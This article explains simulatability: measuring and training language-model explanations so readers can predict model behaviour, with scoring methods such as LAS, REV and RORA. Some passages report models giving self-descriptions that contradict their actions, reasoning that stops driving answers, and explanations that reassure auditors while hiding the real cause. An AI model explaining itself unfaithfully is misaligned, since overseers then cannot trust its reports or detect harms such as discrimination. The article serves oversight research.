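# Training AI models to give explanations that let people predict their behaviour

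## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

A language model that answers a question can also write an explanation of its answer. One way to test whether the explanation is informative is to show it to readers and ask them to predict what the model will do. If they predict better than readers who haven't seen it, the explanation contained some information about the model. In interpretability, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, simulatability means how well someone can predict a model's answers with the help of its explanations. An earlier definition, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), was stricter. It called a model simulatable if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, could step through every calculation in reasonable time. Nobody can do that with a large language model, and later work requires only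 correct predictions.

Since 2020, researchers have used simulatability both to test explanations and to train models to write better ones. Both uses rely on the same procedure.

### The basic loop

The task model is the model whose behaviour needs explaining. It writes a text explanation of its answer, and a simulator reads the explanation and predicts that answer. The simulator can be a person, but *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a second model in place of one. Most large experiments use a model because human readers are slow and expensive.

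Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model. An applicant has a yearly income of 24,000, a short credit history and no savings. The model declines the application and explains that the applicant's income was too low. A reader then predicts the model's answer to a second application, identical except that the income is 48,000. Going by the explanation, the reader predicts approval. The experimenter runs the second application through the model. The prediction scores 1 if the model approves it and 0 if the model declines it again, perhaps because of the short credit history. The average over many applications is a score for the model's explanations. This score can also be used as a reward in training, so that explanations that lead to correct predictions become more likely.

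A prediction is correct if it matches the model's own answer, even if a competent loan officer would have decided differently. An accurate explanation of a foolish decision can therefore earn full marks. The reader might also have predicted approval without any explanation, since lenders generally prefer higher incomes. A careful experiment therefore has the simulator predict both with and without the explanation, and measures the explanation's contribution as the difference in accuracy, called the simulatability gain.

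In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help predict the behaviour of 18 task models, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and income. In most pairs, the two cases differed in one or two features. Five simulator models predicted each task model's answer to the second case, first without its explanation of the first case and then with it. The explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 task models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. So even without special training, the models gave explanations that carried some information about their behaviour, though not much.

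### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two versions of the prediction task. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different, desired output. For the declined applicant, that means naming a change that would get the loan approved. The paper also allowed for "related variants" of this task, one of which has since become the usual version.

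Forward simulation is vulnerable to leakage, where the explanation gives away the model's output. A reader who sees the explanation "income was too low" can tell that the model declined without understanding how it treats income. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanation methods make the forward task trivial in this way. LIME, for example, approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simple weighted sum of features, but its display also includes a predicted probability for the output. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal instead had people study one set of explained examples and then predict the model's output on different inputs.

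They also changed the counterfactual task, because asking people to invent their own edits is hard to do on a large scale. Their participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. Later studies mostly follow this version, in which a counterfactual is a changed version of the explained input, as in the loan example with the doubled income, and counterfactual simulatability is simulatability measured on such inputs.

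A reader told that "income was too low" can infer that the model refused the original application even if income had nothing to do with the refusal, but the explanation helps predict the outcome of the second application only if income affected the decision. The experimenter can also change other details to test for influences that the explanation omits. For example, if only the applicant's first name changes, a reader who trusts the explanation will predict another refusal, so an approval would show that the name affected the decision.

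### Simulatability, faithfulness and plausibility

Simulatability is easy to confuse with two older standards for explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can do well on one of these three standards and badly on another.

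An explanation can be faithful without helping people predict what a model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that fix how it computes an output from an input. The weights are a perfectly faithful explanation because they determine everything the model does. But if the bank gave an applicant the complete list, the applicant would be no closer to knowing what effect doubling their income would have.

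A plausible explanation can be just as useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is factually correct and coherent. Anyone who read it would expect GPT-4 to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

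*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor safety policy, because the model would refuse a student asking about the bombing of Dresden but help a would-be poisoner. The explanation is still simulatable. If it is accurate, a reader can use it to predict every refusal the model will make and to see exactly where the policy fails.

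The relationship between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human makes the predictions. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, so they measure faithfulness by how much the explanation improves prediction. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's decision process, from simulatability, which is how useful the explanation is to whoever receives it.

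Predictive success and faithfulness should be kept apart because an explanation can predict a model's decisions without naming their real cause. Suppose the loan model ignores income and decides by postcode, and the bank's poorer applicants live mostly in the postcodes it rejects. The explanation "income was too low" will then predict most of the model's decisions on real applications, even though it names the wrong cause. Doubling a rejected applicant's income while keeping the postcode the same would expose the error, because the model would still reject the application. How strongly a good score supports a claim about causes therefore depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

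Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision-making process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models. Simulatability has at least the advantage that anyone can check a prediction by running the model.

### Why ordinary training does not produce predictive explanations

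Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For language models, the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct or whether people approve of the response. Neither criterion directly rewards explanations that help people predict the model's behaviour.

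Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes after it. The answer does not necessarily depend on the reasoning that precedes it. A reward for the correct answer is the same whatever the reasoning contains, so a model can still reach correct answers through flawed logic, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) observes.

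Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how rewarding a model only for correct answers changes its reasoning text. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 reasoning tasks. To test whether the reasoning influenced the answer, they cut it off at successive points, forced the model to answer immediately, and checked how much its probability of giving the original answer changed. They also checked whether a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it could also see the question. Training improved accuracy, but the reasoning's influence on the answer fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient on its own for the second model in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.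 Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Models may come to rely on their reasoning text mainly when they cannot learn the task without it.

Human approval fails for a different reason. A rater sees one answer and its explanation, but not what the model would do if the income were doubled. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Raters judge plausibility instead, and Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between plausibility and how well explanations predicted behaviour.

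Fluency alone seems to do little to make a model's answers easier to predict, though raters might be expected to like it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used an automatic method to find the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer to a question about it. They presented this evidence either in a stock template, "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or in a smooth sentence written by GPT-4o-mini. Across three task models, the template raised the simulator's rate of exactly correct predictions by about 10 to 17 points, while the smooth version raised it by about 2. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its polish. However, the template reproduces the influential sentence in full, which a concise rewrite may not.

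Pres and colleagues trace the problem to scoring each output in isolation. A model describes its behaviour in one context and behaves in another, so it can learn to give plausible descriptions without learning to make them true. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Only a reward that compares the two outputs can penalise this mismatch. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built such a reward for chains of thought. The model earns reward when a simulator can use its reasoning to correctly predict its answer to a changed input. Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on what counts as good evidence, so a model can keep deferring to the user's opinion as long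 as its reasoning shows that it does.

### What an overseer would gain

That neutrality is useful to someone who supervises a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that no one can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, and that a notion such as fairness in loan approval may be too abstract to build into the system completely. An auditor at the bank cannot submit every possible application but can read the model's explanations. If these support correct predictions about new applications, each one tells the auditor about far more cases than a single test would. If the model relies on an applicant's postcode, an explanation that mentions it shows the auditor where to look for discrimination, while a more respectable explanation that names income would wrongly reassure the auditor.

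Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add that convincing explanations can make users less able to notice when the model is wrong.

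Mayne and colleagues found that roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the task model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

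Training a model to reduce the simulator's errors can raise the score without improving the explanations. Pres and colleagues show that training can just as well change the behaviour to fit the explanation. The loan model, for example, might start deciding by income because its explanations said it did. Hase and Potts used counterfactuals written by a language model on four datasets. On two of them, simulators became more accurate because the task model's answers had become easier to guess, not because of its reasoning. Poché and colleagues found that simulator models often predict from their own knowledge of the task and that explanations shift their predictions only slightly. It is therefore an open question whether training on this score helps readers understand the model better.

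## Scoring explanations that may give the answer away

Raw simulator accuracy is the share of predictions the simulator gets right when it has both the input and the explanation. A correct prediction counts in full even if the simulator guessed the answer from the input alone or read it in the explanation.

The simulatability gain removes the credit for guessing but rewards leakage, because stating the answer outright is one of the most reliable ways to help a simulator. Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for both guessing and leakage.

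Their own results show that raw accuracy can be very misleading. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, a simulator reading one model's explanations predicted 92.31 per cent of that model's answers. A simulator reading people's explanations predicted 90.11 per cent of those people's answers. The model's explanations were slightly better by raw accuracy, but after the adjustment they scored −1.31, while the human ones scored 14.73.

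### How the score works

Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, as the simulator and trained it to predict the task model's answers, right or wrong. The score requires three predictions for every test example: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. A simulator trained only on complete pairs relies too heavily on the explanation, so without one it predicts less accurately than a model trained on inputs alone. This would make the input-only baseline too low and every explanation look more useful than it is. Hase and colleagues therefore deleted either the whole input or the whole explanation from randomly chosen training examples.

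For each test example *i*, three numbers record whether the simulator was right (1) or wrong (0):

- *a*ᵢ, when it had the input and the explanation
- *b*ᵢ, when it had only the input
- *k*ᵢ, when it had only the explanation

The benefit of an explanation is *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. This is +1 if the simulator needed the explanation to get the answer right, −1 if the explanation turned a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 if it made no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if *k*ᵢ = 1. The score is then

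LAS₁ = the average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₁ + LAS₀)

and multiplying by 100 gives percentage points.

One CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners who have pushed themselves too hard might be prone to, and offers "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The task model chose exhaustion and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". The explanation leaks because the simulator could predict the answer from it alone, but it counts as +1 in the leaking group because the simulator could not predict the answer from the question alone.

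The grouping comes from causal inference. Whether the simulator is right depends on the input, what the explanation means, and whether the explanation leaks the answer. Comparing predictions separately within the leaking and non-leaking groups holds leakage fixed. Averaging the two groups' results with equal weight then keeps the larger group, nearly always the leaking one, from dominating the result.

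### An example with ten loans

Suppose the bank's model explains ten loan decisions, and a simulator can tell the decision from the explanation alone in eight of them.

| Explanations | Number | Right with explanation | Right without | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 8 | 6 | +25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 0 | 1 | −50 |
| All | 10 | 8 | 7 | +10 |

The raw gain is +10 points, because the simulator is right eight times with the explanations and seven times without them. LAS is the mean of +25 and −50, which is −12.5.

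Both scores use the same two group averages but weight them differently. The raw gain weights each group by its size: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (−50) = 10. LAS weights the groups equally, so one non-leaking explanation counts as much as four leaking ones. The bank has only two possible decisions, so a simulator that gets the decision wrong from the explanation alone must have predicted the opposite one. The two non-leaking explanations therefore suggest the wrong decision. Perhaps one of them lists the applicant's steady job as a strength, but the model refuses the loan. The raw gain is still positive because the eight leaking explanations, which are the easy cases, outweigh these two.

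The raw gain is still the right measure of how much these ten explanations helped with these ten decisions. LAS instead estimates how much they would help if half of all explanations leaked the answer, which is an artificial condition for most collections of explanations.

### Human and model explanations in 2020

Hase and colleagues found that most of the human-written explanations in two existing collections leaked the answer. CoS-E contains explanations for CommonsenseQA, and e-SNLI contains explanations for SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In tests with the simulator, about 85 per cent of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97 per cent of those in e-SNLI leaked.

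They then compared the human explanations with those of four kinds of model, all built on T5-Base and trained on the human examples. Two of these, which they call rationalising models, write the explanation from both the input and an answer. The two reasoning models write it from the input alone. Each type had a serial version (ST), which feeds the explanation into a separate model that answers the question, and a multi-task version (MT), in which a single model learns both to answer and to explain.

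| Source of explanations | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11 | 14.73 | 98.36 | 4.31 |
| Rationalising, serial (ST-RA) | 88.53 | 10.32 | 99.84 | 6.74 |
| Reasoning, serial (ST-RE) | 82.21 | 3.76 | 93.87 | 0.55 |
| Rationalising, multi-task (MT-RA) | 92.31 | −1.31 | 99.97 | 4.34 |
| Reasoning, multi-task (MT-RE) | 81.05 | −7.07 | 93.72 | −15.83 |

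The best method, ST-RA, came close to the human score on CommonsenseQA and exceeded it on SNLI (6.74 ± 4.53 against 4.31 ± 1.97 for humans), though the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable. Where a simulator can already predict most answers from the input, explanations can help only a little.

Knowing the answer improved the explanations in both versions. A multi-task reasoning model (MT-RE) produces its answer and its explanation separately from the same input, so the explanation can support a different answer. Such an explanation cannot give the real answer away, so it falls into the non-leaking group and misleads the simulator. Hase and colleagues found MT-RE's low scores in this group. The serial reasoning model's explanations tended to leak on questions that the simulator could already answer without help, so they added little.

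ST-RA avoids the mismatch by generating one explanation for every possible answer. A second model then scores each answer together with its explanation and picks the best pair. Each explanation is therefore written after a candidate answer but before the final choice. This makes the explanation agree with the answer, but only because it was written to support that answer, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanation identifies what led the model to its choice.

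Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found a similar advantage with a simpler test. They trained a model to pick the correct answer from an explanation and the list of options, without the question. On CoS-E it succeeded 84.84 per cent of the time with human explanations, 62.00 per cent with explanations that a model wrote just after its answer, and 53.47 per cent with explanations that a model wrote from the question alone. They argue that the difference arises because a model explaining from the question alone must first choose an answer implicitly, without having been trained to answer. The test measures how often the correct answer is recovered, so explanations that faithfully support a mistake lower the result.

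### Where the correction falls short

LAS gives the non-leaking group half the weight, so when most explanations leak, the score depends heavily on a few cases. The SNLI test set has 9,824 examples. If 97 per cent of explanations leak, fewer than 300 do not, and each of those counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. In the loan example, one more correct prediction in the non-leaking group would have raised LAS by 25 points, from −12.5 to +12.5, but the raw gain by only 10.

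The published LAS scores vary with the random seed and the simulator. When Hase and colleagues retrained all the models with two other random seeds, the SNLI score of MT-RE changed from −15.83 to −5.55 and −4.66, and the CommonsenseQA score of ST-RA ranged from 7.24 to 13.43. Replacing the T5 simulator with RoBERTa-Large, another language model, lowered the score of the same human SNLI explanations from 4.31 to −1.09. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same across seeds but sometimes changed with the simulator, so a LAS score describes an explanation together with a particular simulator.

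Treating leakage as all-or-nothing seems a smaller problem. An explanation can hint at an answer more or less strongly, and we can measure how strongly by the probability the simulator gives that answer when it sees only the explanation. Hase and colleagues used this probability to sort explanations into different numbers of groups, from 2 to 100, and LAS typically changed by less than a point.

More doubtful is whether the label picks out the right explanations. With three options to choose from, a simulator that learned nothing from an explanation would still be right about a third of the time, and the explanation would count as leaking. Wording can also mislead it. Someone who chose New York City as the place likely to have more than just a kosher restaurant explained that "kosher restaurant is not in new york city". The simulator named New York City from this sentence, so it counted as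 leaking, although taken literally it rules the answer out. On CommonsenseQA the simulator had not even practised the task. Hase and colleagues tuned how often to delete each part in training, and there the best setting never deleted the input. The simulator therefore made its first predictions from explanations alone when it had to decide which of them leaked. (Their comparison with human simulators, and with the ratings of crowdworkers, belongs to a later section.)

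Leaking is not a fault in itself, as Hase and colleagues say. A good reason for an answer will usually point to that answer. "Income was too low" gives away the refusal, but it may also be the true and useful reason for it. LAS therefore does not penalise leaking explanations and only stops them from outweighing the others.

The averaging separates leaking explanations from non-leaking ones, but it does not distinguish explaining an answer from restating it. Within the leaking group, "The answer is exhaustion" earns the same +1 as a proper reason whenever the simulator could not have guessed the answer without it. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on ECQA, a newer set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA. The human explanations had a LAS of 0.365 on a scale from −1 to 1, while sentences that merely stated the answer scored 0.506. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no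 questions, every such sentence leaked, so the non-leaking group was empty and LAS was undefined.

### Scores for new information

One repair is to compare each explanation with an empty one. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, take the question and the answer and join them into a statement that explains nothing. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", it reads "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluator model to predict the answer from this empty statement and another to predict it from the statement plus the explanation. For an answer *y*, an empty statement *b* and an explanation *r*, the score is

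REV = log *p*(*y* given *r* and *b*) − log *p*(*y* given *b*)

If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing beyond the empty statement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less probable.

Using probabilities also removes an ambiguity in LAS, where a score of zero for a single example may mean either that the explanation was useless or that it was excellent but the simulator could have predicted the answer without it. Chen and colleagues applied LAS and REV to 250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for correct answers, and LAS was zero for 56 per cent of them. In 80 per cent of cases, the sign of REV agreed with human judgements of whether the explanation supported the answer.

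REV also bears on whether explanations should come before or after the answer. Chen and colleagues found that explanations written after the model's answer had higher REV scores on all four datasets they tried, and crowdworkers who judged 230 ECQA examples also rated them higher. On ECQA, LAS scores were higher for explanations written before the answer. So the evidence for answering first does not depend on LAS, which did not detect the advantage in this experiment. The comparison is not quite clean, though, because when the explanation came first, the experimenters then made the model choose from the listed options, which may itself have weakened the link between explanation and answer.

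REV's weak point is its baseline, the empty statement. Because this statement contains the answer, an evaluator may predict the answer from it with near certainty, which leaves nothing for an explanation to add. Jiang and colleagues found this on StrategyQA, where human explanations had a REV of −0.038 and bare statements of the answer had 0.147. They also found that an explanation which only repeats the question can score highly, because the evaluator sees the question only through the empty statement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV also ignores whether an explanation is factually true, and that the evaluators need good human explanations to learn from.

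Jiang and colleagues instead propose RORA, a score meant to stop the evaluator from relying on words that leak the answer. A small, weak model first learns to predict answers from explanations alone. Because it is weak, it relies on shortcuts, so the words that most affect its predictions are probably the leaking ones. A second model rewrites those words to suit each of the other possible answers and leaves the rest of the explanation unchanged. The evaluator then trains on the original and rewritten versions, with a penalty that favours a rule that works equally well on all of them. The rewritten words no longer reliably indicate the right answer, so the evaluator has to use the rest of the explanation. Blanking out the leaking words works less well, because the grammar around a gap can show, for example, that the missing word was "not".

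On ECQA, RORA gave human explanations 1.30, the same explanations with the answer added 1.33, and the bare answer 0.025, which is the desired pattern. On StrategyQA, its scores correlated moderately with human ratings of individual explanations (0.36, against 0.05 for REV). However, computing RORA requires several trained models, and if the penalty is too strong, the evaluator also discards useful content and all scores fall towards zero.

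### Testing the scores themselves

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) sets out three conditions that a simulatability score should meet. The score should be highest when the explanation is simply the task model's answer, since nothing agrees with the answer better. It should change when an edit to the explanation alters its meaning, and stay the same when the edit doesn't. It should not depend on how well the task model does its task.

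The first condition requires the highest score for the kind of explanation that LAS was designed to discount. Chan and colleagues are aware of this and treat leakage as a separate matter. They are concerned with the simulator's prior knowledge. A simulator resembling the one used in LAS gained only 9.10 points on e-SNLI when it received the task model's answer, because it could already predict most answers from the input. A simulator with the same architecture but no pretraining (no earlier exposure to large amounts of text) gained 54.77 points. The pretrained simulator's gain also differed by about 33 points between questions that the task model got right and those it got wrong, compared with about 2 points for the simulator without pretraining.

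The researchers also tried the idea on people, who cannot set aside what they already know. Five annotators predicted answers to 50 questions in plain English and again with every letter shifted one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Giving them the model's answer raised their accuracy by 51.6 points in plain English and by 71.6 points in cipher.

A simulator without prior knowledge isolates the contribution of the explanation, but is less like any reader who would use the explanation. Chan and colleagues concede a deeper problem. If the bare answer is the best possible explanation by this measure but reveals almost nothing about how the model reached it, then agreement between explanation and answer cannot be enough to make an explanation good. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports the same problem with newer simulators, where naming the predicted class beats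 every explanation method tested when experimenters replace the answer labels with anonymous ones.

Wiegreffe and colleagues test a weaker requirement, that a model produces its answer and explanation by related means. LAS, REV and RORA score only the finished texts, so they would not show whether a model had learned to produce both well by unrelated means. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore interfered with the model while it was producing them, in one test by adding increasing amounts of random noise to its internal representation of the input. On a question about why people eat hamburgers with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation under light noise. At a certain level both broke down, and the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across their datasets, answers and explanations broke down at similar levels of noise.

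In the other test, they identified the input words that most influenced the answer, removed them, and retrained the model. This harmed the explanations more than removing random words did, and removing the words that mattered most for the explanation also harmed the answers. Both results suggest that the model uses some of the same internal processes to produce answers and explanations. A faithful explanation requires both results but, as the paper says, they don't guarantee one, since a model may draw on the same words for its answer and for an invented justification.

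### Keeping the explanation out of the test

All of these scores show the evaluator an explanation and then try to correct for how much it gives away the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by withholding explanations at test time. It compares this to a graduate school applicant studying past applications and decisions. If the admissions committee also explains those decisions, the applicant should become better at predicting future ones, for which no explanation is available yet. An explanation such as "We received far too many applications" reveals that an application was rejected but doesn't help the applicant predict the next decision.

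In the experiments, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's decisions, with or without explanations of the training examples, and then predicts decisions on new inputs. The value of the explanations is the difference in accuracy with and without them. A student trained on 600 film reviews that people had classified as positive or negative reached 75.5 per cent without explanations. It reached 81.5 per cent when the passages people had highlighted as decisive guided which words it attended to, but only 75.2 per cent when it had to learn to reproduce those highlights as a second task. The score therefore also depends heavily on how the student uses an explanation.

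Leakage cannot occur in such a test, because the student never sees an explanation alongside the input whose answer it must predict. But Pruthi and colleagues can score only a whole collection of explanations, after training a student on hundreds of them. Counterfactuals allow a similar test for a single explanation.

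## Testing explanations on changed inputs

Suppose a model answers yes to the question "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, the explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction, even though it was consistent with the first answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al.), which gives this example, was the first study to measure counterfactual simulatability for free-form written explanations.

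Testing an explanation on a different input removes the simplest form of leakage, because an explanation that only says "The answer is yes" doesn't help people predict the model's answer to another question. Explanations that do help with other inputs are also more useful in practice, because people don't want to read a separate explanation for every input.

A weaker form of leakage remains if the second input is so similar to the first that the model nearly always repeats its answer, because a reader can then predict well by guessing the same answer. Experimenters can guard against this by choosing inputs on which the answer often changes, or by comparing readers who have the explanation with readers who have seen only the original answer.

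### From an explanation to predictions

In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the task model first answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then reads the explanation and writes follow-up questions, called counterfactuals, that the explanation seems to settle. Readers decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each counterfactual. The experimenters drop the questions for which it implies no answer, put the rest to the task model, and count how often its answers match the readers' predictions.

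A mixture of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated ten follow-up questions for each explanation on StrategyQA. The questions were meant to be answerable from the explanation, but readers could infer an answer to only about 59 per cent of them.

Annotators can disagree about what an explanation implies. One explanation said that a monkey would not outlive a human being, because monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model was apparently comparing lifespans. Others disagreed, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore framed the task as logical entailment, asking annotators whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entails an answer to the new question. Annotators could fill gaps with common sense, but they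 had to accept whatever the explanation stated, even if it was wrong. For example, if a model explains that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can, annotators should predict that it will say pigs can too, since pigs are omnivores.

Even with these rules, people agreed only moderately on StrategyQA, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.49), and GPT-3.5 did worse (0.34). Chen and colleagues used human readers for StrategyQA and GPT-4 as the simulator for a second dataset, Stanford Human Preference, where the task is to choose the more helpful of two replies to an online post.

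### Precision and generality

Let *C* be the set of follow-up questions that the explanation settles. For each question in *C*, the reader infers an answer and the task model gives one. Chen and colleagues define two scores:

precision = the share of questions in *C* on which the inferred answer matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two different questions in *C*

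The simplest of several similarity measures divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to".

GPT-4 explained that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. The table below uses this explanation to show how the scores work. GPT-4's answer about pork belly is real, and the other rows are hypothetical.

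| Follow-up question | Answer the reader infers | GPT-4's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Is it hard to find ham in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Is bacon popular in Rabat? | No | No | Right |
| Does Casablanca have an airport? | None | – | Dropped |

Three questions remain and the reader is right about two of them, so precision is 67 per cent. The pork belly and ham questions share three of their six distinct content words ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca"), which gives a similarity of 0.5. Neither shares a content word with the question about Rabat, so the other two pairs score 0. The average similarity is 0.17, so generality is 0.83. If the third question had been "Is it hard to find bacon in Casablanca?", generality would have been 0.47.

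Scoring explanations on precision alone would favour narrow ones. "Muslims do not consume pork" settles fewer kinds of question than "Humans do not consume meat", and a model's answers might be consistent with it more often. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and generality, so one can't be used to estimate the other. Generality measures the variety of questions an explanation settles but not their number, so an explanation that settles two very different questions out of ten can score higher than one that settles all ten.

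These results are dated, but later work started from them. On StrategyQA, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Whether the model explained before or after answering made no clear difference. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. That is worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, as expected if readers believed the false explanation while the model's answers remained consistent with its original, correct one.

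Like raw accuracy, precision has no baseline, which makes it hard to compare across tasks. Explanations had an average precision of 89.0 per cent on Stanford Human Preference and 79.8 per cent on StrategyQA, although the models were less accurate at the preference task. The difference may be due to better explanations on the preference task, or to the fact that a reader can often tell which of two replies a model will prefer just by looking at them.

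### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues supply the missing baseline by measuring the simulatability gain. Even without the explanation, their simulators see the original question and the task model's answer to it. If *A*₀ is the simulator's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, then

normalised simulatability gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The normalised version divides the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 33 per cent. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent is a gain of only 5 points but a normalised gain of 50 per cent. A value of 100 per cent means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative value means the explanations lowered accuracy.

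Normalising makes easy and hard cases more comparable, but it also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 98 per cent, one more correct prediction in a hundred raises the normalised gain by 50 points. The measure therefore works best on inputs whose answers are hard to guess.

### Eighteen models on seven datasets

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early test with a no-explanation control, tried several explanation methods on yes-or-no questions about safety-related topics. On average, none of them helped a GPT-4 simulator predict a model's answers better than it could with no explanation.

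Mayne and colleagues found more favourable results for recent models explaining themselves. Three of their seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Another three cover whether an employee will leave, whether a bank customer will accept an offer, and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group of people or another. The study used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, each pair made up of an original case and a counterfactual. For the first six datasets, the counterfactual was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features.

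Normalised gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 task models. The table shows a selection. Its last column gives the share of explanations that led all five simulators to the wrong prediction.

| Task model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) | Misled all simulators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
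| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
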